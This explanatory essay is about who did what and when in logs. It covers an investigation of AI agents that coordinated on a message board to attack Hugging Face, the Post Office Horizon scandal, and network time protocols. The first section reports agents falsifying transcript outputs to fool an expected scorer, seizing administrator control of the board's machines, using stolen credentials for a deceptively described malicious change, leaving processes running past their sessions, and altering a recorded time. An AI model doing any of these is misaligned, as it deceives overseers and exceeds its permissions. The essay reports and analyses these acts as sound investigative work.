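Many agents took their names from their tasks. The one that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after the program it had to attack and the number of the bug it was supposed to use. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task arrived and chose the name PHASEONE[big] to avoid confusion with the first. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a phase in one of the agents' joint projects and learned only on their third visit that it was a name. By then, PHASEONE[big] had sent other agents hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active.

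The published report may contain a smaller mistake of the same kind. It names one agent as V8REG_OS1608, but in its message the agent asks for answers addressed to V8REG. Another message, which the report dates to 21:13, contains "OS2113", so "OS1608" probably gives the time the agent wrote, 16:08.

On 13 July, one agent admitted on the board that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and that the post had set off an action. A different agent then published a public key next to its name and began signing its important messages. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and the board had 429 signed messages, a tiny share of the total.

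The signatures proved less than certificates would have, because no authority had checked who owned each key. A signature showed only that a message came from whoever had first published that key under that name, and only if someone verified it. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

### Tracing 100 messages to their writers

The investigators could identify a post's author more reliably from the transcripts than from the names, because a transcript shows the command that created each post. If they found that command, they knew which agent instance had written the post, whatever name it used.

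To find out how often this worked, they drew a random sample of 100 messages (excluding files) from 7 to 13 July and had an AI agent search the transcripts for each one. The agent found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases. In six more it found the likely writer but not the action, and in one it found neither. Given the sample size, the true share of messages that investigators could trace to an exact action may be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

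The failures show how an action can be missing from a log even when its author is known. Three messages appeared after the writer's transcript had ended, one of them 30 minutes later and another about three and a half hours later. The last came from a program that the agent had left running in the background. Either the transcript was missing its end, or the program kept running after the agent had stopped. If the program kept running, it's debatable whether the agent "wrote" the message, although it certainly wrote the program.

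Two other messages came from a single agent whose container had been reset. The reset returned the agent's memory and transcript to an earlier state but left the message board unchanged. The agent later found its own messages and reasoned about the fact that it didn't remember sending them. The investigators could still attribute the messages to it from their content and this reasoning. The episode raises the old question of whether a restarted process is the same process. Treating it as the same agent was clearly right for finding out who wrote the messages, but anyone who wanted to know what the agent knew at a given moment would have to treat the periods before and after the reset separately.

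The investigators concluded from the sample that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of it. A separate estimate put the loss from resets at 3–4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with those figures. The more complete data also made the investigators confident that a name usually referred to the same agent throughout, though they still found cases of mistaken identity.

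The test could not detect messages that agents had deleted from the board, since those messages would not appear in the sample. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had obtained administrator control of the machines that ran it. Wijk and colleagues found agents trying to edit or delete messages and saw no attempt succeed, but they had no transcripts from 19 July. They consider significant tampering unlikely but cannot rule it out. The copy also did not cover messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, such as through external file-sharing services.

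### What the first set of transcripts left out

The investigators started with less complete records. On their first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had picked these by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the vulnerabilities the agents used.

That is a sensible way to find the agents that broke in, but a poor way to measure how much is missing. On the second visit, the investigators ran an earlier version of the tracing test. Fifteen of the 100 sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI later found the writers of six with a more detailed search. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. OpenAI estimated that the selected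 transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search, much like one the investigators had proposed. It collected every transcript from the ExploitGym tests of 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address followed by "zz", the letters that agents began their messages with. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It did not depend on anyone's judgment of which agents mattered, but it would still miss an agent that never used the main board.

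The larger set of transcripts changed the investigators' account considerably. With only the smaller set, they had been very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. Now they could follow a project from the agent that proposed it to the agents that carried it out. They also discovered that some transcripts contained falsified commands, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They never found the agent that introduced signatures. It was absent from the first set of transcripts, and they had no time to look again on the third visit.

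If the investigators had published after the second visit, their report would have given a misleading overall picture, even if it had dated and attributed every action correctly. They reduced this risk by measuring how complete the transcripts were, which required a second record (the message board) that OpenAI had not filtered in the same way.

### Correct time, correct agent, false entry

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, the agents had falsified the records of commands. In one test, a transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". In another, an agent ran a command that should have created a file. The transcript shows an output, but the file did not exist. By 11 July the agents could make a transcript show one command while a different one ran.

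The agents wanted this ability because they expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts for how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI wasn't running any such check. All the falsified records that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and no transcript they found showed an agent using the technique to hide a long series of actions. They point out that a very successful falsification might be impossible to detect from the transcript, but they doubt that one exists because they would expect to see intermediate cases between crude tests and perfect concealment.

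Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no tampering it observed had affected its monitoring logs. Both could be true if the monitors read a different record, or if OpenAI meant only attempts to rewrite entries afterward. The investigators saw many such attempts but none that succeeded. OpenAI does not explain the difference. The investigators' evidence is stronger on the narrower question of whether an agent could falsify a transcript at all, because they describe specific commands with outputs those commands could not have produced.

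A falsified entry can have an accurate time and belong to a correctly identified agent. The falsification would not show up in the reconstructed timeline, which establishes when a step took place, or in the message tracing, which establishes who took it. A digital signature from the harness would not reveal it either. The false output could also have been a date, which would have introduced a wrong time into the reconstruction. The investigators report no such case, and their checks would have rejected a time that was clearly out of sequence.

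Agents can also falsify a time directly. OpenAI describes an agent in training whose task was to publish a post on a test website with an "updated" time of noon on 22 April 2025. The website offered no way to set the time, so the agent gained administrator rights on the machine and changed the recorded time.

To check what a command really did, an investigator needs evidence from outside the part of the system that the agent could alter. Hugging Face's servers kept their own logs of the actions that reached them, but there may be no second record of a command that ran entirely inside an agent's container. The agents' written reasoning helped here, because they made little effort to falsify it and often remarked on their success when a false output appeared. This was lucky, and it would be unwise to rely on the written reasoning of an agent that was trying to deceive human readers.

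### The model that read the transcripts

There was too much material for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits provided by OpenAI. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had run on the same model. The other 95% had run on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not access.

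Greenblatt did most of the transcript analysis. In a post on X, Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" and said that the agents doing the analysis were about as capable as those under investigation. The analysis agents made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. Their analyses also tended to favor the agent they were reading about. One attacker had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent's review of the case suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had obtained approval from the other agents on the board.

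The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. This affects some of their findings more than others. Analysis agents helped write the code that estimated the times, and the code has known faults, but the 20 exact times from OpenAI provide an outside check. A traced message can be checked by looking up the action in the transcript, and OpenAI repeated an earlier version of the tracing test on a larger sample. The count of 96 falsified transcripts has less support. The search missed several known cases, including one by PHASEONE10841, so the true number is probably higher.

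## Post Office Horizon: software actions recorded as a person's

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system, in its branches in 1999. People who read its records mistakenly assumed that the user name on an entry belonged to the person who had acted. Horizon is not an AI system and is much simpler than an AI agent, but readers of AI logs could easily make the same mistake.

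Subpostmasters, who run most branches as self-employed contractors, had to pay for any shortfall, the amount by which a branch's cash and stock fell below Horizon's figure. The Post Office itself prosecuted many who couldn't explain a shortfall, usually for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The first volume of the report from Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry (July 2025) put the number of people convicted at about 1,000. An Act of Parliament quashed convictions in bulk on 24 May 2024. Software faults had created many of the shortfalls, so the wrong amounts in Horizon's records probably did more harm than the wrong names. But the wrong names made it harder for subpostmasters to show that they hadn't caused the losses.

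### User names and log extracts

Everyone who served customers was supposed to have a separate user name and password. Horizon recorded the user name, date, time, terminal and amount for each transaction, and grouped the items for one customer into a numbered session. The user name identified only the login, so if an assistant used a terminal that the subpostmaster had left logged in, the entries would have been recorded under the subpostmaster's name.

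Post Office investigators could look up transactions in Credence, the Post Office's own reporting system. For a fuller record, they sent an audit record query (ARQ) to Fujitsu, which supplied and ran Horizon. Fujitsu retrieved the branch's data from an archive, filtered it into a spreadsheet and, for court cases, provided a witness statement. Prosecutors could then present the spreadsheet as a record of what a named user had done and when.

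In April 2021 the Court of Appeal reviewed 42 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* and quashed 39, because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. In many of those cases, the Post Office had not obtained ARQ data.

Fujitsu protected the archived files with checksums, a form of hash, so its staff could test whether a file had changed since it entered the archive. The test could not show whether a clerk, an automatic process or a Fujitsu engineer had created an entry.

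### The reversal at Lepton

On 4 October 2012 a customer at the post office in Lepton, a village in West Yorkshire, paid a telephone bill of £76.09. The customer withdrew £80 from a bank account to cover it and received £3.91 in change. According to Horizon's records, someone then reversed the payment. The Post Office sent the branch a correction for £76.09, which the subpostmaster paid. But he denied reversing anything and brought in a forensic accountant, because he thought his reputation was at stake.

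Helen Rose, of the Post Office's security team, investigated and wrote a short report in June 2013. Credence attributed the reversal to JAR001, the subpostmaster's user name. It also classed the transaction as an "existing reversal", which normally requires a clerk to enter the number of the original session. A reader would have concluded that the subpostmaster had looked up the payment and deliberately cancelled it. The entry would also have looked suspicious, because a clerk who reverses a customer's payment and keeps the cash leaves much the same record.

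Rose asked Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence in prosecutions, what had happened. Jenkins explained that Horizon had saved the customer's session centrally, but something had then interrupted the terminal. When the subpostmaster logged in again, Horizon's recovery process automatically reversed the payment under the subpostmaster's user name.

Jenkins couldn't tell what had failed. If the terminal lost its connection, it should have printed a receipt, from which the clerk would have known that the bill was unpaid and the customer was owed £80. Jenkins found no sign of one, so the terminal may have crashed and restarted, which may have left the subpostmaster without clear instructions.

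Jenkins could identify the reversal as automatic because Fujitsu's detailed data had a code for recovery, which the standard ARQ spreadsheet left out. The Post Office used the standard spreadsheets in court, and Rose worried that staff who didn't know which extra data to request might give a false picture. She proposed a separate code for reversals made by the system, and Jenkins replied that adding a column to the spreadsheet would be fairly simple.

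Rose wrote that Horizon had behaved as it should, and she didn't expect this kind of reversal to cause large losses. Most of what the entry recorded was true. The reversal occurred, the user name was the one then in use, and nobody had altered the entry afterwards. The order of events was also right, since the subpostmaster's login came before the reversal and triggered it. But he had not chosen to reverse the payment and may not have known that Horizon had done so.

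### Remote access under branch identities

Fujitsu's support staff could also add transactions to a branch's accounts from their own offices. For years the Post Office denied that anyone could alter branch transactions remotely. The question came to trial in *Bates v Post Office*, brought by 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters. Mr Justice Fraser decided it in the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* on 16 December 2019.

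Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit and delete transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent, and that they had sometimes changed branch data remotely. Richard Roll, who worked in Fujitsu's support team in the early 2000s, had described such changes. Fujitsu's witnesses at first disputed much of his account, but accepted important parts of it before or during the trial.

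How easily someone could recognise an insertion depended on where Fujitsu made it. In the first version of Horizon, which branches used until 2010, each terminal kept a numbered list of messages and exchanged copies with central servers. A transaction inserted at a central server normally had a terminal number above 32, higher than any real terminal in a branch, so an expert who knew this could spot it. But engineers could also connect to a branch terminal and insert the transaction there. It then had an ordinary terminal number and could carry the user name of whoever was logged in.

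The version that replaced it in 2010 had a special tool for inserting corrections, which labelled them as Fujitsu's. According to Fujitsu's evidence, staff had used this tool only once. Some engineers also had a more powerful role that let them change the central database directly, and they had used it more than 2,000 times. Many of those uses may have had nothing to do with branch accounts, but it is hard to know because until July 2015 the log for this role recorded only when engineers logged on and off, not what they did.

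The trial concerned Horizon in general, so Fraser did not decide whether an engineer had caused any particular claimant's loss. But the judgment establishes that a subpostmaster's user name on a transaction did not prove that the subpostmaster had made it, and that the subpostmaster had no practical way to find out who had.

Fraser also criticised the witness statements that accompanied log extracts. The statements contained a standard assurance that the system had been operating properly at all material times. Fraser found that Fujitsu had a "party line" for such statements and that one of its witnesses had tried to mislead the court by denying that there was one.

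### The presumption that computers work correctly

The standard assurance closely followed a law that Parliament had repealed years earlier. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred computer-produced documents from criminal trials in England and Wales unless the party relying on them could show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made them inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly "at all material times", or that any fault had not affected the documents' accuracy.

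In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement, and Parliament did so in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that since 2000 courts have applied a rebuttable common law presumption that a computer was operating correctly. If the defence can show that the software may not have been working properly, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it was.

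Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, criticises the Law Commission for reasoning from simple devices such as breath-testing machines. A breath tester does one job, and a technician can check it against a known sample. Horizon connected thousands of branches to central servers, and its faults often depended on a rare combination of events. A system like that can work correctly for most of the day and still get one transaction wrong.

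A defendant usually needs the other side's records to show this. The Lepton subpostmaster knew that he hadn't reversed the payment, but the code that confirmed it was in Fujitsu's data. The Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, February 2026). The problem extends beyond criminal law to disputes over payments, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze).

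This problem gets worse as systems age. Before Horizon, some branches used an accounting program called Capture, which came on floppy disks and ran on separate computers. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office had no information about Capture when he first raised it, so campaigners had to piece together how it worked. According to Hansard, the first Capture conviction was then on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

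The main argument for the presumption is practical. Thimbleby, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, calls the presumption naive but accepts that it speeds up litigation by avoiding technical examination of computers. For example, courts handle large numbers of driving offences, and few of the defendants dispute the equipment. In 2024 the government argued that almost all criminal cases rely to some extent on computer evidence, so a change could hold up prosecutors. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the Lords, replied that such wide use of computer evidence is also a reason to test it, according to Hansard.

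Both points have merit, but they do not require the same rule for every document. A court can accept an undisputed speed reading without assuming that a complex accounting system was right about a disputed loss. Bringing back section 69 would not ensure that anyone properly tested a system. Fujitsu's witnesses kept giving the old assurance after the law stopped requiring it, and a standard sentence in a witness statement could satisfy a new requirement just as easily.

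Rose and Jenkins both thought that Horizon had been working properly when it produced the Lepton entry. If they were right, a prosecutor could truthfully have told a court so, under section 69 or under the presumption, while presenting an extract that made an automatic reversal look like the subpostmaster's decision. The dispute over reliability largely leaves out this problem. To detect it, the court would also have had to ask what the user name on a reversal meant.

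### Reform since 2025

From 21 January to 15 April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption. It proposed that any change to the presumption should apply only to evidence that software, including AI, generates. Its examples were accounting programs such as Horizon, automated fraud detection and automated reports based on records that staff enter into handheld devices. It wanted to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, emails, photographs and breathalyser readings.

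This boundary would be hard to apply to a transaction log. When a clerk types in a bill payment, Horizon records a human act, but when the recovery process reverses the payment, Horizon generates the entry itself. Both appear in the same spreadsheet, and at Lepton the standard version gave no way to tell them apart. An AI agent's log may similarly mix a person's instructions with actions that the agent chose. The court might need to settle who or what had acted before deciding which rule applied.

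The ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses, but its page still showed no outcome in September 2026. Members of the Lords meanwhile tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. Chakrabarti proposed reinstating section 69, then withdrew that amendment in February 2026. The next month she offered a replacement that would have abolished the presumption. Under it, computer evidence would have been admissible if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

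The second version addresses much of the concern about delay, because undisputed evidence would need no extra proof. But a defendant would still need to know enough about the system to challenge its evidence, and Kidron asked how people could make their case without proper access to that system.

Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the Lords that other countries have stricter rules. Citing a letter from the minister, he said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He said their criminal courts had kept working. This is good evidence that courts can function without the English presumption, but weaker evidence that such rules would expose a misleading user name, because the Lepton entry was unaltered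 and came from a system that Fujitsu believed was working.

Arbuthnot had the impression that the minister, Baroness Levitt, wanted to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases, instead of through the bill. Hansard shows that Chakrabarti withdrew the second amendment on 10 March. The *20 March 2026 minutes* (2026) of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, contain no discussion of computer evidence. The chair expected work on a wider review of the criminal courts to occupy the committee for months. In June the committee made *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October. These changed procedures for sentencing, warrants and vulnerable witnesses, among other things, but not the parts on expert and hearsay evidence.

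### Records that separate people, programs and administrators

Horizon's records could have distinguished the three kinds of act without any advanced technology. They needed to keep the account under which something happened separate from the person or program that did it:

| What happened | What a reader might see | What the record would need |
|---|---|---|
| A subpostmaster reverses a payment | The subpostmaster's user name and a reversal | A marker that someone requested the reversal at the terminal, with the login and the original session |
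| The recovery process reverses a payment | The same user name and type of reversal | The name of the process, the interrupted session and the login that triggered recovery |
| A Fujitsu engineer inserts a transaction at a branch terminal | The user name of whoever was logged in | The engineer's own account, the exact change, the reason and the person who approved it |

The software would have to set the marker itself when it receives a request from the keyboard or starts an automatic process. A field that an engineer could fill in freely would be little more reliable than the user name. Engineers would also need individual accounts, and a log of their commands on a system they could not change. Otherwise, an engineer with enough access could insert a transaction with a marker that made it look like a clerk's.

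Anyone preparing an extract for court would have to include these fields. Fujitsu already had the code that explained the Lepton reversal, but it was useless to anyone who had only the standard spreadsheet and didn't know to ask about it. A defendant would also need the original records and enough explanation to understand the codes.

A marker for keyboard input would show that a person had acted, but not which person. The Post Office would have needed a better way to establish who was at the terminal, such as a personal card that staff had to insert and remove, or terminals that locked quickly when idle. Keyboard input is also a less useful test when a user's AI agent can operate the same program under the user's login.

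## Network time and its failures

The times in the Lepton records were accurate enough to show that the subpostmaster logged in before the reversal. Investigators can't assume that every log is this accurate. A computer's own clock drifts, so the computer takes the time from another computer, which took it from a third, and an error anywhere along this chain can end up in the logs at the far end.

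### From atomic clocks to a log

Network time originates at national laboratories. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calculates US national time as a weighted average of 16 atomic clocks on its campus in Boulder, Colorado, according to Michigan Public (2025). The US Naval Observatory keeps its own version of UTC, and GPS satellites broadcast the data that a receiver needs to calculate it. NIST and the Observatory also run internet time servers.

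Engineers number the steps of the chain as strata. *Fixing When Your Domain Traveled Back In Time* (Morowczynski, 2012), a guide for Microsoft's customers, puts atomic clocks and GPS satellites at stratum 0 and the computers that read them directly at stratum 1. Stratum 2 servers get the time from stratum 1, and so on. In a typical Windows company network, one main server, at stratum 3, gets the time from a stratum 2 server on the internet, and the other machines get it from the main server, either directly or through one another. An AI agent on an ordinary office machine might therefore be at stratum 4 or 5.

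Computers use the Network Time Protocol (NTP) at most of these steps. APNIC Labs' *Revisiting Time* (2026) describes NTP's objective as synchronising a client (the computer requesting the time) with UTC accurately and stably.

### The four timestamps

A client can't simply copy the time from a server's reply, because the reply is already out of date when it arrives. NTP corrects for this with four timestamps. The client's clock reads T1 when the request leaves. The server's clock reads T2 when the request arrives and T3 when the reply leaves. The client's clock reads T4 when the reply arrives. The client then calculates

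offset = ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) / 2

delay = (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2).

The offset is how far the client's clock is behind the server's, and the delay is the total time the two messages spent on the network.

Suppose the timestamps are T1 = 100, T2 = 175, T3 = 176 and T4 = 131 milliseconds. The reply seems to arrive before it left because the clocks disagree. The offset is (75 + 45) / 2 = 60, so the client's clock is 60 milliseconds slow. The delay is 31 − 1 = 30 milliseconds.

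The calculation assumes that the request and the reply each took half of the delay, 15 milliseconds. If the request took 25 milliseconds and the reply 5, the client's clock was 75 − 25 = 50 milliseconds slow, and the estimate is wrong by 10. In general, the error is half the difference between the two travel times. Neither travel time can be negative, so the true offset must lie between 45 milliseconds (if the request took the whole delay) and 75 (if the reply did). The error is therefore never more than half the delay, provided that the server's clock is right.

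Encryption does not fix this, because an attacker can delay a message without reading or changing it. If the two journeys in the example really were equal and an attacker held the reply for two seconds, T4 would be 2,131. The client would calculate an offset of −940 and set its clock back by almost a second instead of moving it forward by 60 milliseconds. But the calculated delay would also rise to 2,030 milliseconds, which would be a warning sign. *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (2024) lists two defences: rejecting replies that took too long, and querying several servers chosen at random. If the attacker held the reply for less time, the delay would be harder to distinguish from ordinary congestion.

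### Failures at the source

Three well-documented failures show that the harm a fault causes depends little on how long it lasts. A fourth failure, at another NIST campus, produced a much larger error than the Boulder failure did in the same month.

| Failure | Largest error | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Naval Observatory, November 2012 | 12 years | 52 minutes | Some company networks refused logins and stopped sharing account data |
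| GPS, January 2016 | 13.7 microseconds | Almost 14 hours | Some precise timing equipment went wrong, but navigation did not |
| NIST Gaithersburg, December 2025 | About 10 milliseconds | At least two days, roughly | Most of the site's servers kept giving out the wrong time |
| NIST Boulder, December 2025 | 5 microseconds at most | About two days | None for people who got the time over the internet |

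On 19 November 2012, the Naval Observatory's servers gave the year as 2000. The observatory's timekeepers apologised in an emailed reply and estimated that the error lasted from 21:07 to 21:59 UTC, but they did not give a cause. Guldenschuh (2012) passed the reply on to other network operators in *NTP issues from 11/19/2012*. Bambenek (2012), in *Behind the Random NTP Bizarreness of Incorrect Year Being Set*, attributed the error to a server reboot.

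The error did the most damage in networks with servers running Windows Server 2003, which by default accepted a new time however far it was from their own. Some problems continued after the clocks were right again. Windows servers regularly copy account data from one another and record when they last succeeded. A server that copied data while its clock was set to 2000 recorded a date in 2000. Once the clock returned to 2012, the last successful copy appeared to be 12 years old. This exceeded the limit of 60 or 180 days, so the server stopped copying.

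Morowczynski advised looking for entries dated 2000 between entries dated 2012 to recognise the fault. This works only if the log is still in the order the server wrote it. Sorting the entries by time would move the false ones to the top and remove the clue.

Later versions of Windows Server ignored any time that differed from their own by more than 48 hours. This limit would have stopped the 12-year jump but not an error of 47 hours, and it gave no protection while a machine was restarting. With a much tighter limit, a machine whose clock is already badly wrong will reject the correct time. A client can avoid much of this difficulty by comparing several independent servers and ignoring one that disagrees with the rest.

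The GPS failure was far smaller. GPS keeps its own time, and the satellites broadcast a correction that converts it to UTC. Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues report in *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly* that one or more of 15 satellites broadcast a faulty correction from 23:26 on 25 January 2016 to 13:11 the next day. It made a receiver's UTC wrong by 13.0 microseconds, or by 13.7 if the receiver left out one term of the conversion formula.

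Receivers could have detected the fault, because a correction is normally valid for six days and this one had a reference date in May 2014. Many receivers checked the date and ignored the correction, and every place on Earth was always within view of a satellite broadcasting a correct one. The operators learned of the problem from users. According to an Air Force statement reproduced by Chronos Technology (2016), they verified the reports at 07:49 UTC, more than eight hours after the first faulty broadcast.

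The failure at NIST's Boulder campus turned out to be less serious than first reported. The campus lost mains power on 17 December 2025, at about 22:23 UTC according to Tom's Hardware's *NIST warns several of its Internet Time Service servers may be inaccurate*. Two days later, NIST's Jeff Sherman announced that the Boulder time scale had failed and that he would try to switch off its internet servers to keep them from spreading the wrong time. *NTP at NIST Boulder has lost power* (2025), a discussion among operators of time servers, reproduces his notice.

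By 21 December Sherman had changed his mind and decided to leave the servers on. A backup generator had failed after two days of running, but batteries had kept the clocks going. In *Update on Boulder Internet Time Services and atomic time scale*, Sherman (2025) explains that he left the servers on because he could now see that the time was probably no more than 5 microseconds off. He told Michigan Public's reporter that the connection had failed between some of the clocks and the systems that measure and distribute the time.

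Sherman (2025), in *Final update on Dec. 19 incident at Boulder site*, confirmed the limit of 5 microseconds and concluded that internet users had not been affected. That conclusion is convincing because uneven delays on the internet typically add about a millisecond of uncertainty, 200 times as much. Some laboratories and companies that get more precise time from NIST over optical fibre did notice the failure. Those that compare their clocks with NIST's through GPS switched automatically to NIST's clocks at Fort Collins, which NIST normally keeps within 20 nanoseconds of Boulder's.

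The first failure was at Gaithersburg, Maryland, where the single atomic clock behind the campus's internet time servers jumped by about 10 milliseconds on 6 December. *Atomic time source failure at NIST Gaithersburg campus* (Sherman, 2025) reports that one server detected the jump and stopped giving out the time, while another shut down for unknown reasons. The others continued because the jump was too small to trigger their automatic checks, and Sherman chose to let them run unless the error grew. That suited users who needed only approximate time. A 10-millisecond error would rarely matter in a log that records whole seconds, but it could easily reverse the order of two database entries a few milliseconds apart.

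### Leap seconds

Two logs can also disagree when both clocks are working as intended. Timekeepers occasionally add a leap second to keep UTC within 0.9 seconds of time measured by the Earth's slightly irregular rotation. The last minute of that day has 61 seconds and ends at 23:59:60. Many programs can't handle this, so some operators, including Google, "smear" the extra second over a day by slowing their clocks by about 12 parts per million from noon to noon.

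Just before the leap second at midnight, a smeared clock is half a second behind UTC. UTC then inserts the extra second, which leaves the smeared clock half a second ahead, and the difference shrinks to zero by noon.

Suppose a harness with an ordinary clock sends a command at 23:59:59.6, and a database with a smeared clock receives it 0.1 seconds later. The database logs the arrival at 23:59:59.2, so the command seems to arrive 0.4 seconds before it was sent, even though neither clock is faulty. An investigator who applies the ordering rule to logs from that day has to know which machines used smeared clocks or add half a second to the error bound.

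### Attacks on NTP

In 2015 and 2016 Aanchal Malhotra and colleagues at Boston University showed that an attacker could cause clock errors. One method used the "kiss-o'-death", a message that a server sends to make a client send fewer requests. An attacker elsewhere on the internet could forge this message and stop the client from correcting its clock. An attacker between the client and its server could do more, especially just after a restart, when the main NTP program would accept a large change to the clock.

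They also attacked broadcast mode, in which a server sends out the time without waiting for requests. An attacker could record genuine messages and resend them later, and they still passed the authentication check because a real server had produced them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on digital clocks, attributes the weakness to the one-way traffic, because a client that has sent no request has nothing to match the message against.

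The developers of the NTP software fixed several of these faults. But the software runs on systems of every size, and SIDN's *Security for Network Time Protocol standardised in RFC 8915* points out that some of them stay in use for years without updates. More importantly, a client using ordinary NTP still cannot check who sent a reply.

Authentication would not stop every attack. *SoK* also describes how researchers disrupted clients across entire countries by adding a handful of malicious servers to the NTP Pool, a large collection of public time servers that volunteers run. Such a server doesn't need to impersonate another, because clients have already selected it.

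### Network Time Security

Network Time Security (NTS), which the IETF published as RFC 8915 in 2020, lets a client check that a reply came from the right server and that nobody changed it on the way. The exchange has five steps:

1. The client opens an encrypted connection to a key server and checks the server's certificate.
2. Both sides derive the same secret keys from the connection. The key server also gives the client several cookies, which contain those keys in a form that only the time server can decrypt.
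3. The client sends the time server an ordinary NTP request, together with a random identifier, one cookie and a check value that it computed with a secret key.
4. The time server decrypts the cookie to recover the keys and verifies the request. Its reply contains the time, the same identifier, a new cookie and a check value of its own.
5. The client verifies the check value and the identifier before it uses the time.

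With the cookies, the time server doesn't have to store keys for every client. Anyone can still read the timestamps, which doesn't matter because the time is not a secret.

The fifth step rejects forged replies and old replies that an attacker resends, but it accepts delayed replies and wrong times from genuine servers. If the Naval Observatory had used NTS in 2012, its servers would still have sent the year 2000, with valid check values.

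The first step involves a circular dependency, because a machine needs roughly the right time to check a certificate and must check a certificate to get the time through NTS. In *NTS Pool experiments*, a discussion among server operators, one operator describes machines that start with their clocks too far off to accept any NTS server's certificate. They either stay unsynchronised or get their first time from an ordinary NTP server, which leaves them open to attack at that moment. The operator's solution was an Ubuntu service whose certificates are valid for an extremely long time.

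In *Securing time with NTS*, a talk at the FOSDEM conference in February 2026, Nijveld said that NTS had seen "very little adoption so far". He said that almost every device still uses ordinary NTP by default, and that most laptops use a simplified version that relies on a single server. He knew of no program for the simplified version that supported NTS.

Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, switched new installations to an NTS-capable program in version 25.10, but machines upgraded from an older version keep their old program. Adoption is difficult partly because NTS has no equivalent of the NTP Pool. *NTS extensions for enabling pools* (Venhoek, Nijveld and Schoolderman, draft, July 2026) proposes a key server that would distribute clients among many time servers without requiring changes to the clients. Tweede golf's *A safe Internet requires secure time* describes plans for such a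 public pool and for adding NTS to the simple time program that many Linux servers use.

### Roughtime

Roughtime addresses the case that NTS leaves open, in which a genuine server gives the wrong time. In the protocol that *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) specifies, a client starts with a list of servers and their public keys, including at least three working servers run by different organisations. It sends the first server a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The server returns the time, a radius (its own bound on the error, in whole seconds) and a digital signature that covers both. The signature also depends on the nonce, so the server can't have signed the reply in advance.

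The client makes its next nonce by hashing the first server's entire reply together with a new random number, and sends that nonce to the second server. Nobody could have computed the nonce without the first reply, so the second server must have signed its reply after the first server did. The client links a third server to the second in the same way. These links establish a happened-before relation between the replies that an outsider can check.

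If M is the time in a reply and R is its radius, any earlier reply i and later reply j must satisfy

M(i) − R(i) ≤ M(j) + R(j).

The earliest possible time of the first reply, in other words, can't be after the latest possible time of the second. The client goes through the servers twice in the same order, for a reason that an example makes clear. Suppose server A's clock is an hour slow:

| Reply | Server | Signed time | Radius |
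|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 13:00:00 | 3 seconds |
| 2 | B | 14:00:00 | 3 seconds |
| 3 | C | 14:00:01 | 3 seconds |
| 4 | A | 13:00:02 | 3 seconds |

The first three replies are consistent, because an outsider cannot rule out that the client waited an hour between A and B. The fourth is inconsistent with C's reply because A signed it later, yet its latest possible time, 13:00:05, is before C's earliest, 13:59:58.

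The client can now publish the requests, replies, random numbers and public keys as a report. Anyone can recompute the hashes and check the signatures, so no server can deny what its key signed. The report proves that at least one server signed a wrong time, but not which one, or whether the cause was dishonesty, a fault or a stolen key. Here B and C agree, which suggests that A was wrong, unless B and C rely on the same bad source. Ladd and Dansarie don't settle who would judge such reports, but suggest that "a court of human observers" on an online forum might be enough.

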